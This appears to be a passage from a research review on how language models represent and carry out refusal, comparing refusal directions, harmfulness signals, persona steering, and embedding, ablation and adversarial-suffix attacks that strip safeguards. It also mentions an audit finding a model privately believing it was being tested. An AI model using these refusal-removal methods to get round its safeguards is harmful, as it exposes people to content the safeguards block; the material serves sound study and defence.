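
Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests that lack necessary information, call for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including over-refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

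A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks. Joad and colleagues took the harmless average from the same pool of requests for ten of the 11 directions. If the averages for two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. Two directions could therefore reach the typical similarity merely because they start from the same point.

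Joad and colleagues added each refusal direction in turn while the model answered 200 requests, half of which it should refuse. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on those requests and 93–100% on the harmless ones. The directions' effects could hardly have differed at that strength, since the model was refusing almost everything. The paper also reports results at lower strengths, where the directions for non-safety refusals took effect slightly more gradually but followed much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

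The wording of the refusals did differ. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced curt statements of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar pattern for two directions, one for refusals due to missing knowledge and one for safety refusals. Adding either generally made refusal more common, and the reason the model gave depended on the direction.

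Ablation separated the directions more clearly. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing after ablation. The last column is for a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

| Model | Least effective single-kind direction | Most effective single-kind direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
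| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still one vector, so these results partly support the single-direction account that the paper's title disputes. One direction can suppress most refusals of many kinds if researchers compute it from varied enough requests. The figures for Llama 3 8B are low, whereas Arditi and colleagues reported a near-total effect in the same model. Joad and colleagues used a broader set of requests and computed each direction from 32 requests of each type rather than 128, which may partly explain the gap.

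To see what the directions share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active across the kinds of refusal, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few kinds. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely shared features, which would explain why adding any of them has a similar effect.

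### Judging harm and refusing

In the 2024 data, harm and refusal nearly always coincided. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template that follows it. Arditi and colleagues had used only template tokens.

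At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. A harmful request that the model answered still resembled the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and that same harmful request resembled the harmless ones. The pattern held in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means direction at each place. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction raised refusal to 94% at its most effective layer, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%.

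One experiment tested whether the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction do the same thing. After each request, the model was asked whether the request could cause harm, and was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful would therefore lead to "Certainly", while a tendency to sound like a refusal would lead to "No". On harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answer toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

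The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous, because a vector that merely favored negative replies would also leave the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction gives stronger evidence. It made the model refuse ordinary requests and answer "Certainly" in this task, and a vector that only pushed the model toward the words of a refusal could not do both. A vector that made the model treat the request as more harmful would explain both effects.

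Some jailbreaks appear to exploit the separation between a model's harmfulness and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues found that optimized suffixes and hand-written templates lowered the refusal signal, while in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rephrasings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests made them comply but barely changed their harmfulness signal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a related failure across languages, where a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

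The harmfulness signal is good enough to build a detector on, but the detector is more reliable against some attacks than others. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues' detector caught 75.0% of successful persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The detector caught 53.5% of successful template attacks, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3.

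### A persona that suppresses refusal

Zhao and colleagues' results concern a signal that normally leads to refusal, but refusal also depends on signals about how the model is supposed to behave. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona using instructions that told the model to be compliant or the opposite. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, where −1 would mean the two directions were exactly opposite.

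Adding the persona direction at a late layer nevertheless cut Llama's refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The table gives the Llama results and the results of attempts to undo the effect two layers later. The last column counts replies that were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful content.

| Intervention in Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Complied | Degenerate |
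|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then refusal direction added | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Persona added, then persona direction removed | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, then random direction removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

More than half of the replies under the persona were degenerate, so much of the lost refusal did not become useful compliance. The most informative result is the recovery to 85.9% when Zhong and Li removed the persona direction two layers after adding it, which shows that the effect still depended on the direction there. Removing it two layers further on restored refusal to only 49.8%, presumably because the layers in between had already acted on it. Zhong and Li emphasize a higher figure, 96.8%, but they obtained it by removing the direction at the layer where they had just added it, which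 mostly cancels their own intervention.

Zhong and Li argue that the small cosine between the persona vector and the refusal direction rules out direct cancellation. The small cosine makes cancellation less likely as a full explanation, but a large vector can cancel a good deal even when it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. With a cosine of −0.18, adding a persona vector of length 10 lowers the component along the refusal direction by 1.8.

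Zhong and Li also conclude that the persona acts downstream, after the model has computed refusal and before it expresses it. This fits the finding that adding the refusal direction at a late layer partly restored refusals, while adding it at an early layer did not. But their method builds in some of that conclusion, because they inserted the persona at a late layer. The experiment shows that a late change can block refusal, but not where a persona takes effect when an ordinary prompt evokes it. They contrast their result with earlier work by Lee, Breck and Arditi, which traced causes upstream of the refusal direction to features that represent what a prompt is about.

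### Different directions, the same opening words

Two directions can produce the same behavior without representing the same thing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows this for another kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of inventing an answer. Kazei obtained three directions in Qwen3 1.7B. The first came from a classifier that separates refusals from wrong answers, the second was a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the third came from using gradient descent to maximize the probability of a refusal's opening words.

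The three directions lay 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet moving the activation along any of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals, usually with "As". Only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, and the rest answered the question. Kazei then wrote the opening words into the reply without changing any activation, and again about a third ended in refusal. The directions seem to have worked by determining the first word, after which the model continued as it normally would from that word.

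Kazei did not test whether these directions match the one for refusing harmful requests. The same ambiguity could arise for that direction, because Arditi and colleagues chose it using a score that also depends on the first token. They guarded against this by excluding the last layers and checking complete replies.

### Three claims about one direction

Discussions of the refusal direction often conflate three claims: that one direction is enough to change refusal, that refusal is one-dimensional, and that the direction is the model's concept of harm. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

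The claim that one direction is enough to change refusal is well supported. It was true of all 13 original models, and Joad and colleagues' mixed direction extends it to several kinds of refusal. However, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) points out that making a model refuse by adding a vector doesn't establish reliable control through a single direction. Marshall and colleagues' experiments support this caution, since some models didn't respond fully even when the researchers fixed the component along the direction for every request.

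The claim that refusal is one-dimensional can mean several things. The cones and the representationally independent directions refute the claim that only one direction carries refusal, and the features specific to certain kinds of refusal count against the claim that all refusals look alike inside the model. Later layers may still combine many signals into one quantity, with the model refusing when that quantity is high enough. Joad and colleagues' 11 directions have similar effects when added, which fits this narrower claim, but none of these experiments measures such a quantity directly.

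The weakest claim is that the direction is the model's concept of harm. Arditi and colleagues left the question open, but Yu and colleagues treat the direction as a predictor of harmfulness and argue that jailbreaks work by making requests look less dangerous. The direction can predict harmfulness very well without being the concept, and Zhao and colleagues' exceptions show that the two are distinct. They may not be fully separate in every model, since Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the direction from Llama 3.1 also made its moral judgments less accurate.

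The simple account remains a good first approximation. Finding the vector requires only averages over a few hundred requests, and ablating it suppresses refusal about as well as ablating one that Wollschläger and colleagues trained for the purpose. In Gemma 2 2B, they had to combine four independent directions to do better. Later researchers made most of their corrections to the account using its original methods of subtracting averages, adding vectors and ablating them.

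The single-direction account is usually right about whether a chat model's refusals of plainly harmful requests can be switched off from inside. It is much less useful for predicting what could still make the model refuse once the direction is removed. A harmfulness signal might remain at the end of the request, or other directions might be enough to produce a refusal. In Llama 2, a system prompt was enough to restore many refusals after the direction was removed.

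## Accurate enough to exploit, accurate enough to defend

The same partial explanation of refusal can be good enough for an attacker and too incomplete for a developer. An attacker who knows the refusal direction can use it without knowing what else makes a model refuse. A developer protecting the model also has to worry about every other way of making it comply, including ways nobody has found yet.

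### Two standards

Let $A$ be the set of changes that an adversary can make to the model or its input. Each change $\delta$ has an attack success rate $s(\delta)$ and a cost $c(\delta)$, which might be money, computation or skill. Suppose the adversary will spend at most $B$, and the developer can tolerate a success rate of at most $\tau$. An explanation is accurate enough to exploit if it leads the adversary to at least one affordable change that works ($\exists$ means "there is"):

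$$\exists\,\delta\in A:\quad c(\delta)\le B \ \text{ and }\ s(\delta)>\tau$$

It is accurate enough to defend if the developer can use it to produce a model in which no affordable change works ($\forall$ means "for every"):

$$\forall\,\delta\in A \ \text{ with }\ c(\delta)\le B:\quad s(\delta)\le\tau$$

The developer can meet the second standard by making a change fail or by making it too expensive.

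For a given model, exactly one of these two statements is true, whatever anyone knows about it, but the first is easier to prove. An attacker can test a change by running the model, and a single change that works proves the first statement. A developer can't prove the second by testing, because activations and embeddings vary continuously and there are infinitely many changes to try. The developer needs an argument that also covers untested changes, and an explanation of how the model refuses is the obvious place to look for one.

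Shah and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they grade interpretability methods by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. For red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, they think low confidence is enough, because the method only has to suggest attacks worth trying. Using interpretability to argue that nobody can break the model would take high confidence. They rate seven kinds of method and give none of them a high grade. Steering vectors, the family that includes the refusal direction, get a low grade, and tracing how a model's components work together gets a medium one.

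### An invented model with two causes

Suppose a model computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from each request and refuses whenever

$$2a + b - 1.5 > 0$$

A harmful prompt has $a = b = 1$, and a typical harmless one has $a = b = 0$. Researchers don't know the formula, but they can remove either number by setting it to 0 or add it by setting it to 1. The table gives the formula's value after each intervention, with the last column for a retrained version of the model.

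| Prompt and intervention | Original, $2a + b - 1.5$ | Retrained, $2a + 2b - 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | 1.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses |
| Harmful, $a$ removed | −0.5, complies | 0.5, refuses |
| Harmful, $b$ removed | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |
| Harmful, both removed | −1.5, complies | −1.5, complies |
| Harmless, no change | −1.5, complies | −1.5, complies |
| Harmless, $a$ added | 0.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |
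| Harmless, $b$ added | −0.5, complies | 0.5, refuses |

In the original model, removing $a$ ends refusal and adding $a$ causes it, the same two results that led Arditi and colleagues to call their direction necessary and sufficient. Removing or adding $b$ doesn't change the decision. The researchers would correctly conclude that $a$ causes refusal. But $b$ supplies a third of the total on a harmful prompt, so they would be wrong to conclude that it plays no part. On a less typical prompt, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the model refuses with a score of 0.5, and removing $b$ alone would make it comply.

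An attacker doesn't need to know any of this. "$a$ causes refusal" names one intervention that works, so it meets the first standard.

Now suppose a developer uses the same explanation to train the model to refuse even when $a$ is missing. Training might, for example, double the weight on $b$, giving $2a + 2b - 1.5$. Removing $a$ no longer prevents refusal, so the explanation was accurate enough to defend against the attack based on it. But without $a$, the refusal must come from something else, so the defense's success also shows that the explanation was incomplete.

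The explanation is also out of date. In the retrained model, removing either number alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Researchers can make the same mistake with real models that haven't been retrained. Shah and colleagues warn about backup heads, which are attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the heads that normally do it.

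Removing both numbers still makes the retrained model comply, and this may be no harder than the first attack. If $a$ and $b$ are two coordinates of one activation, the difference between the harmful average (1, 1) and the harmless average (0, 0) includes both, and ablating that direction sets both to zero. An attacker who repeats the difference-in-means procedure would then break the retrained model without learning that refusal has two causes. If $a$ and $b$ appear in different layers and point in different directions, the attacker has to find and remove each one, which takes more work.

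The defense also makes the model refuse some harmless questions. A question about the history of phishing might have $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The original model answers it, while the retrained one refuses. A harmful prompt from which an attacker has removed $a$ has the same values, so no formula in $a$ and $b$ can refuse one and answer the other. If the attacker removes both $a$ and $b$, a harmful prompt has the same values as an ordinary harmless one, and a model that refused it would have to refuse nearly everything. If the adversary can remove every sign of harm that the model uses, the developer of this model can't meet the second standard and still have a useful product. The developer would have to limit what the adversary can do or make the attack harder to carry out.

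### One working intervention is enough

The argument that partial explanations favor exploitation has three premises: one sufficient cause is enough to break a behavior, a defense must hold against the best available attack, and a partial explanation does not bound what it omits. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes a similar argument about computer security in general. A defender is uncertain about the whole system, while an attacker has to resolve that uncertainty for only one path through it. Dykstra uses "partial" to mean limited in scope, not flawed, so an account can be right about everything it covers and still leave the defender exposed.

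The first premise is well supported for refusal. A "sufficient cause" here is an intervention that is enough to stop a refusal, and ablating one direction was enough in most of the tests on older chat models.

However, an attack can succeed for reasons other than those its explanation gives. Someone might remove $a$ believing that it represents illegality, but the model would comply even if $a$ represented danger, or just a tendency to begin replies with "I". The success would confirm little more than that removing $a$ ends refusal. Zhong and Li's persona direction may be a real example, since direct cancellation could account for part of its effect.

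This objection lowers the first standard further, since an explanation can be mostly wrong and still yield an attack. It also makes the explanation look less important to the attacker, because GCG and fine-tuning need no theory of refusal. An explanation helps attackers only as far as it improves on what they could do without it. For the refusal direction, the improvement seems to be mostly a saving in compute, because finding the vector requires so little.

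### Holding against the best attack

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers learned the second premise over several years. Almost none of them tested their defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defenses they examined from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

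Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Some defenses combined many parts, but breaking one or two of them was often enough to defeat the whole defense. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have beaten all 13 defenses, and the team concludes that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

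One of the 13 defenses relied on a partial explanation of attacks. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so its designers replaced a standard component of the network with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Small changes to the image then make the output change abruptly, and the gradient is no longer useful. The designers were right that ordinary gradient attacks need a usable gradient, but images that the network would misclassify still existed, and Tramèr and colleagues found them by searching in a different way.

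They claim only that the published tests could not support what was said about these defenses, not that the underlying techniques are worthless. They aimed to lower each defense's accuracy below the published figure, and a defense that falls short of that figure can still help. In 2025, researchers ran a similar exercise on defenses for language models and also broke most of them.

The second premise depends on what is available, and developers have some control over that. Someone who can only type to a model can't ablate anything, so the explanation is useful to them only if it suggests what to type. Shah and colleagues propose going further and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Dykstra points out that defenders can also reverse the asymmetry locally with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and exploits their incomplete knowledge. None of these options helps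 once the weights are public.

A defense can also be worth having without a guarantee, if it makes an attack harder. In the notation above, raising $c(\delta)$ meets the second standard for every adversary whose budget $B$ is below the new value. A defense that turns an hour's work into a month's would stop many people. It is harder to say how much harm it would prevent. Shah and colleagues think that current red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

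Making refusal harder to remove protects open models less than it seems to, because only one person has to succeed. That person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. The defense therefore works only if removing refusal takes more resources than the most determined person willing to share the result has.

### What an explanation leaves out

The third premise is the hardest to test, since it concerns whatever the researchers have missed. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for some of it. The paper studies circuits, small subsets of a model's components that are supposed to account for its behavior on some task. Researchers usually check a circuit by disabling everything outside it and seeing whether the circuit still does the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

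The main example is GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completing sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model should finish with the recipient's name, and it gets fewer than 1% of these sentences wrong. Four circuits, one of them worked out by hand, matched the model's choice on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The overall match is high because errors are so rare. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model about 99% of the time without explaining any of its mistakes.

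In this case, the missing part could be recovered. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads omitted from the hand-made circuit of 26 attention heads, restored their outputs at selected places in the sentence, and tested the result on new prompts. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The best of the random additions with the same structure reached 41.3%. The restored heads carried information about the object being handed over, among other things. When the researchers replaced that information with what the model computes for "snack", the circuit went back to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

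Zhang and colleagues did not study refusal, but their point applies to refusal too, because a jailbreak is an error from a developer's point of view. Arditi and colleagues filtered exceptions out of their data, which was sensible for finding what normally produces a refusal, and an attacker needs nothing more. But the filtering leaves their account untested on the cases a developer most needs to predict, the harmful requests that the model answers without any intervention. Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction necessary but not sufficient, and passing such a test wouldn't be enough here either, because an adversary can create errors that never occur in a sample of ordinary prompts.

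Some researchers expect more complete explanations soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that individual neurons are much easier to understand than the field had believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In the same article, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks it will be hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. He suggests that a neuron that recognizes pointed objects might do something quite different when another neuron is also active. Such combinations would matter for a defense, as would the 30% of neurons without a clear meaning.

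Even if nobody completes the explanation of refusal, a developer can change the model until the existing explanation is true of it. For example, the developer might train the model so that refusal depends only on known signals. An attacker doesn't have this option and has to understand the model as released.

This is a serious objection, but making an explanation true doesn't always make a model safer. Suppose the developer retrains the invented model so that it refuses when $3a - 1.5$ is above 0. "$a$ causes refusal" is now a complete explanation, but removing $a$ still stops the model from refusing. The developer needs to make a more useful statement true, such as "no single removal ends refusal", which holds for $2a + 2b - 1.5$. In a real model, the developer can't read the formula and has to use tests to infer whether training produced the intended change. Training against a weak attack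 can make the model seem more robust than it is. Tramèr and colleagues found that if the attack used in training often misses inputs that fool the model, the finished model won't resist a stronger one.

### Defending with partial tools

Two large interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work aimed directly at safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). His team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking the networks into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their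 reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems.

One of Anthropic's partial tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is doing. The tool still helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, pointing to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked these findings by other methods.

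In that audit, the defenders, like attackers, needed to find one real problem, and a false lead wasted only the time it took to check. Low confidence is enough for that kind of work. A developer needs higher confidence to claim that no problems remain. Lindsey doesn't make that claim for the new tools, which he considers not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Anthropic can combine such a tool with other monitors because it runs its own models. A developer who releases the weights can use the tool before releasing them, to find weaknesses and train against them. After release, attackers can study the retrained model with the same tools for as long as they like.

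## What embedding-space and activation-level attacks prove

A successful attack shows that a model has a weakness, but whether it also shows how the model refuses depends on how the attacker found the weakness. An embedding-space attack searches for any input vectors that make the model comply, which requires no knowledge of how refusal works. An attack that ablates the refusal direction tests a specific claim about the mechanism, and it could easily have failed.

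### Searching without a theory

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, proposed embedding-space attacks as a threat to open models. The attacker has the weights but doesn't change them. Instead, the attacker places extra vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ after the embeddings $e$ of a harmful request and adjusts them by gradient descent:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big)$$

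The model $F$ processes the two sequences joined together. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model assigns more probability to $y$, a reply that opens by agreeing to help. The formula has no term for refusal. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the size of the vectors because they wanted to see the model's worst behavior.

In four models of 7 billion parameters each, attacks optimized for individual requests succeeded at least once on 99.4% or more of the requests. A single set of vectors optimized on 130 requests also succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining requests, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safeguards.

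One of the four models was Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text rather than to chat. Schwinn and colleagues also used the search on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Without the attack, that model correctly answered 3.6% of their questions about the books. Under attack, it gave the right answer at least once for up to 30.9% of them, close to the 34.5% that the original Llama 2 answered correctly in one try. The same method therefore defeats refusal, classification training and forgetting, which presumably work in different ways.

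That range makes the method useful to an attacker and uninformative about mechanism. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis $H$ depends on how much likelier the result is if $H$ is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid H)}{P(\text{success}\mid \text{not } H)}$$

An unlimited search over embeddings or activations will almost certainly succeed whether or not a model's refusals depend on one direction, so its success is almost no evidence for or against that claim. It does show that the model can still produce the harmful output. That may be all that matters to someone testing a defense, and researchers later used such searches to re-evaluate circuit breakers.

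### Testing one direction

In Llama 2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a search over 20 embeddings can adjust 81,920 numbers. The refusal direction in Llama 3 8B also has 4,096 numbers, but subtracting one average from another determines all of them before anyone tests whether the direction affects refusal. Only the choice among 160 candidate directions was fitted to the model's behavior, which amounts to about seven yes-or-no decisions.

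Ablation leaves so little room for fitting that it is hard to attribute its success to fitting. If refusal did not depend on the chosen direction, ablating that direction would probably affect refusal no more than ablating a random one. The ratio above is therefore large for the claim that this direction affects refusal, but much smaller for the claim that nothing else does, since ablation could work just as well in a model with several causes of refusal.

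The vectors that Wollschläger and colleagues trained by gradient descent fall somewhere between the two kinds of attack. The training could adjust every component of a vector, but each vector had to work on many requests and had to induce refusal as well as remove it, so success is more informative than it would be in an unconstrained search.

Failed ablations can also reveal more about refusal than failed embedding searches, which are most likely the result of poor searching. When ablation failed on Llama 2 with its system prompt, the failure pointed to a source of refusals that the single-direction account had missed.

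### Making an attack more informative

Limiting how far an embedding search can move the input would make it more informative, because the search could then fail. If it fails within a small radius and succeeds within a larger one, the result measures how far the input has to move. Schwinn and colleagues did not examine whether this distance is related to a model's robustness, but suggest that this could be worth studying. Size also matters for activation-level attacks, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

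Vectors optimized for one request might work only because of its exact wording. Vectors that work on hundreds of unseen requests must affect something those requests have in common, though their success doesn't show what that is. Transfer between models would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, but each model has its own embedding space, so an attacker can't simply copy the vectors across. Bosco and Srinivasan had to rotate Llama 3.1's refusal direction before they could test it in other models.

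An intervention on one direction also needs to be compared with interventions on random directions. Steering means adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behavior. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in a random direction could raise the probability of harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A steering attack that succeeds 20% of the time may therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to what its vector represents.

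Yu and colleagues added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to the activations, one at a time, and ranked them by how much each changed the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is good evidence that these directions are unusually damaging, but it doesn't show that they are the most damaging possible. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 99 random vectors will almost certainly miss any small set of more damaging directions.

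Finally, the output has to make sense. Schwinn and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable, and all their models had lower perplexity under attack than without it. This rules out random gibberish, but not text that repeats one sentence, and they did not check whether the replies were correct. Arditi and colleagues' ablation results are easier to interpret because they also tested general ability, and a model that still solves problems about as well as before has probably lost little besides refusal.

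### What one adversarial suffix did

An attacker who can only send prompts can't ablate a direction, but some text might have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.8B using one optimized suffix that bypassed its refusals. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the optimized suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes served as a control because adding any text could change the activations.

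At the last token of the prompt, cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for harmful requests without a suffix and stayed high with random suffixes. With the optimized suffix, it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the optimized suffix was added, their attention shifted to it and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This is a plausible explanation of how a nonsense string can lower the refusal signal. It would be stronger if the researchers had shifted the attention back and found that refusal returned. They acknowledge that the analysis covers only one suffix in one model.

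The result seems to conflict with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues later distinguished the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal, which may explain both findings, because a suffix can lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

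Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, in each of four models, and tested every suffix on the requests it was not optimized for. For each pair, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation against the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

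$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{request}} - \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{request + suffix}}$$

They also measured the size of the shift perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$ and how strongly the request alone activated the direction. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure was related to success when the others stayed at their averages. The first three numeric columns of the table give the factor by which the odds of success change when a measure rises by one standard deviation, with 1 meaning no change.

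| Model | Push against refusal | Perpendicular shift | Refusal signal of the request alone | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 21 | 1.3 | 0.28 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32 | 0.46 | 0.008 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.84 (not significant) | 19% |

Suffixes with a stronger push succeed more often in every model, while the perpendicular shift has a smaller and inconsistent relationship with success. This supports the idea that suffixes work largely by suppressing the refusal direction. It also extends the suffix analysis in Qwen 1.8B, because the data include thousands of failed suffixes. In Llama 3.2, however, the three measures explain less than a fifth of the variation in success, so other factors must account for most of it.

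These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.2. Optimizing suffixes partly for a stronger push raised their success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of the six strengths tested. Optimizing them partly for a larger perpendicular shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% (29 to 53 successes out of 2,000). The push seems to help, but in this model the perpendicular shift may help about as much.

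### Two tests on four kinds of attack

Yu and colleagues make the broadest claim, that ablating the refusal direction is a general mechanism behind jailbreaks. They tested GCG, PAIR, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and hand-written templates on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

In one test, they kept only the attacks that succeeded and measured how each kind changed the activations on average. If $\mathbf{x}(p)$ is the activation for a harmful prompt $p$, and $A(p)$ is the attacked version of that prompt, the average shift over $n$ prompts is

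$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\big[\mathbf{x}(A(p)) - \mathbf{x}(p)\big]$$

They then computed the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{s}$ and $-\mathbf{r}$, the reversed refusal direction. For all four attacks and all three models, this similarity was well above that between $\mathbf{s}$ and a direction computed from random groups of prompts.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine can easily be above chance without being large. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A shift that had a cosine of 0.4 with the refusal direction would be far above that, but 84% of its squared length would still be perpendicular to the refusal direction.

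More seriously, the test can't separate cause from effect. Yu and colleagues measured activations near the end of the prompt, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, they mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Any successful jailbreak leaves the model about to comply, so its activations should resemble those for harmless requests, however the jailbreak worked. Zhao and colleagues make this point about such comparisons in general.

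The other test intervenes. Yu and colleagues ran the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the component along the refusal direction to $\bar{c}$, its average on the original harmful prompts:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \bar{c}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Resetting the refusal signal sharply reduced the success of all four attacks. This is stronger evidence than the cosine because the reset would have changed nothing if the jailbreaks had lowered the signal only as a side effect, with no influence on the reply. The jailbreaks therefore depend on a low refusal signal, at least in these three models.

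### Why restoration doesn't settle the question

The result doesn't show that jailbreaks act only on the refusal direction. The invented model refuses when $2a + b - 1.5$ is above 0, so a jailbreak that removes only $b$ makes it comply with a harmful prompt that has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. Resetting $a$ to 1, its average on harmful prompts, then raises the score to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The model refuses again, even though the jailbreak didn't change $a$.

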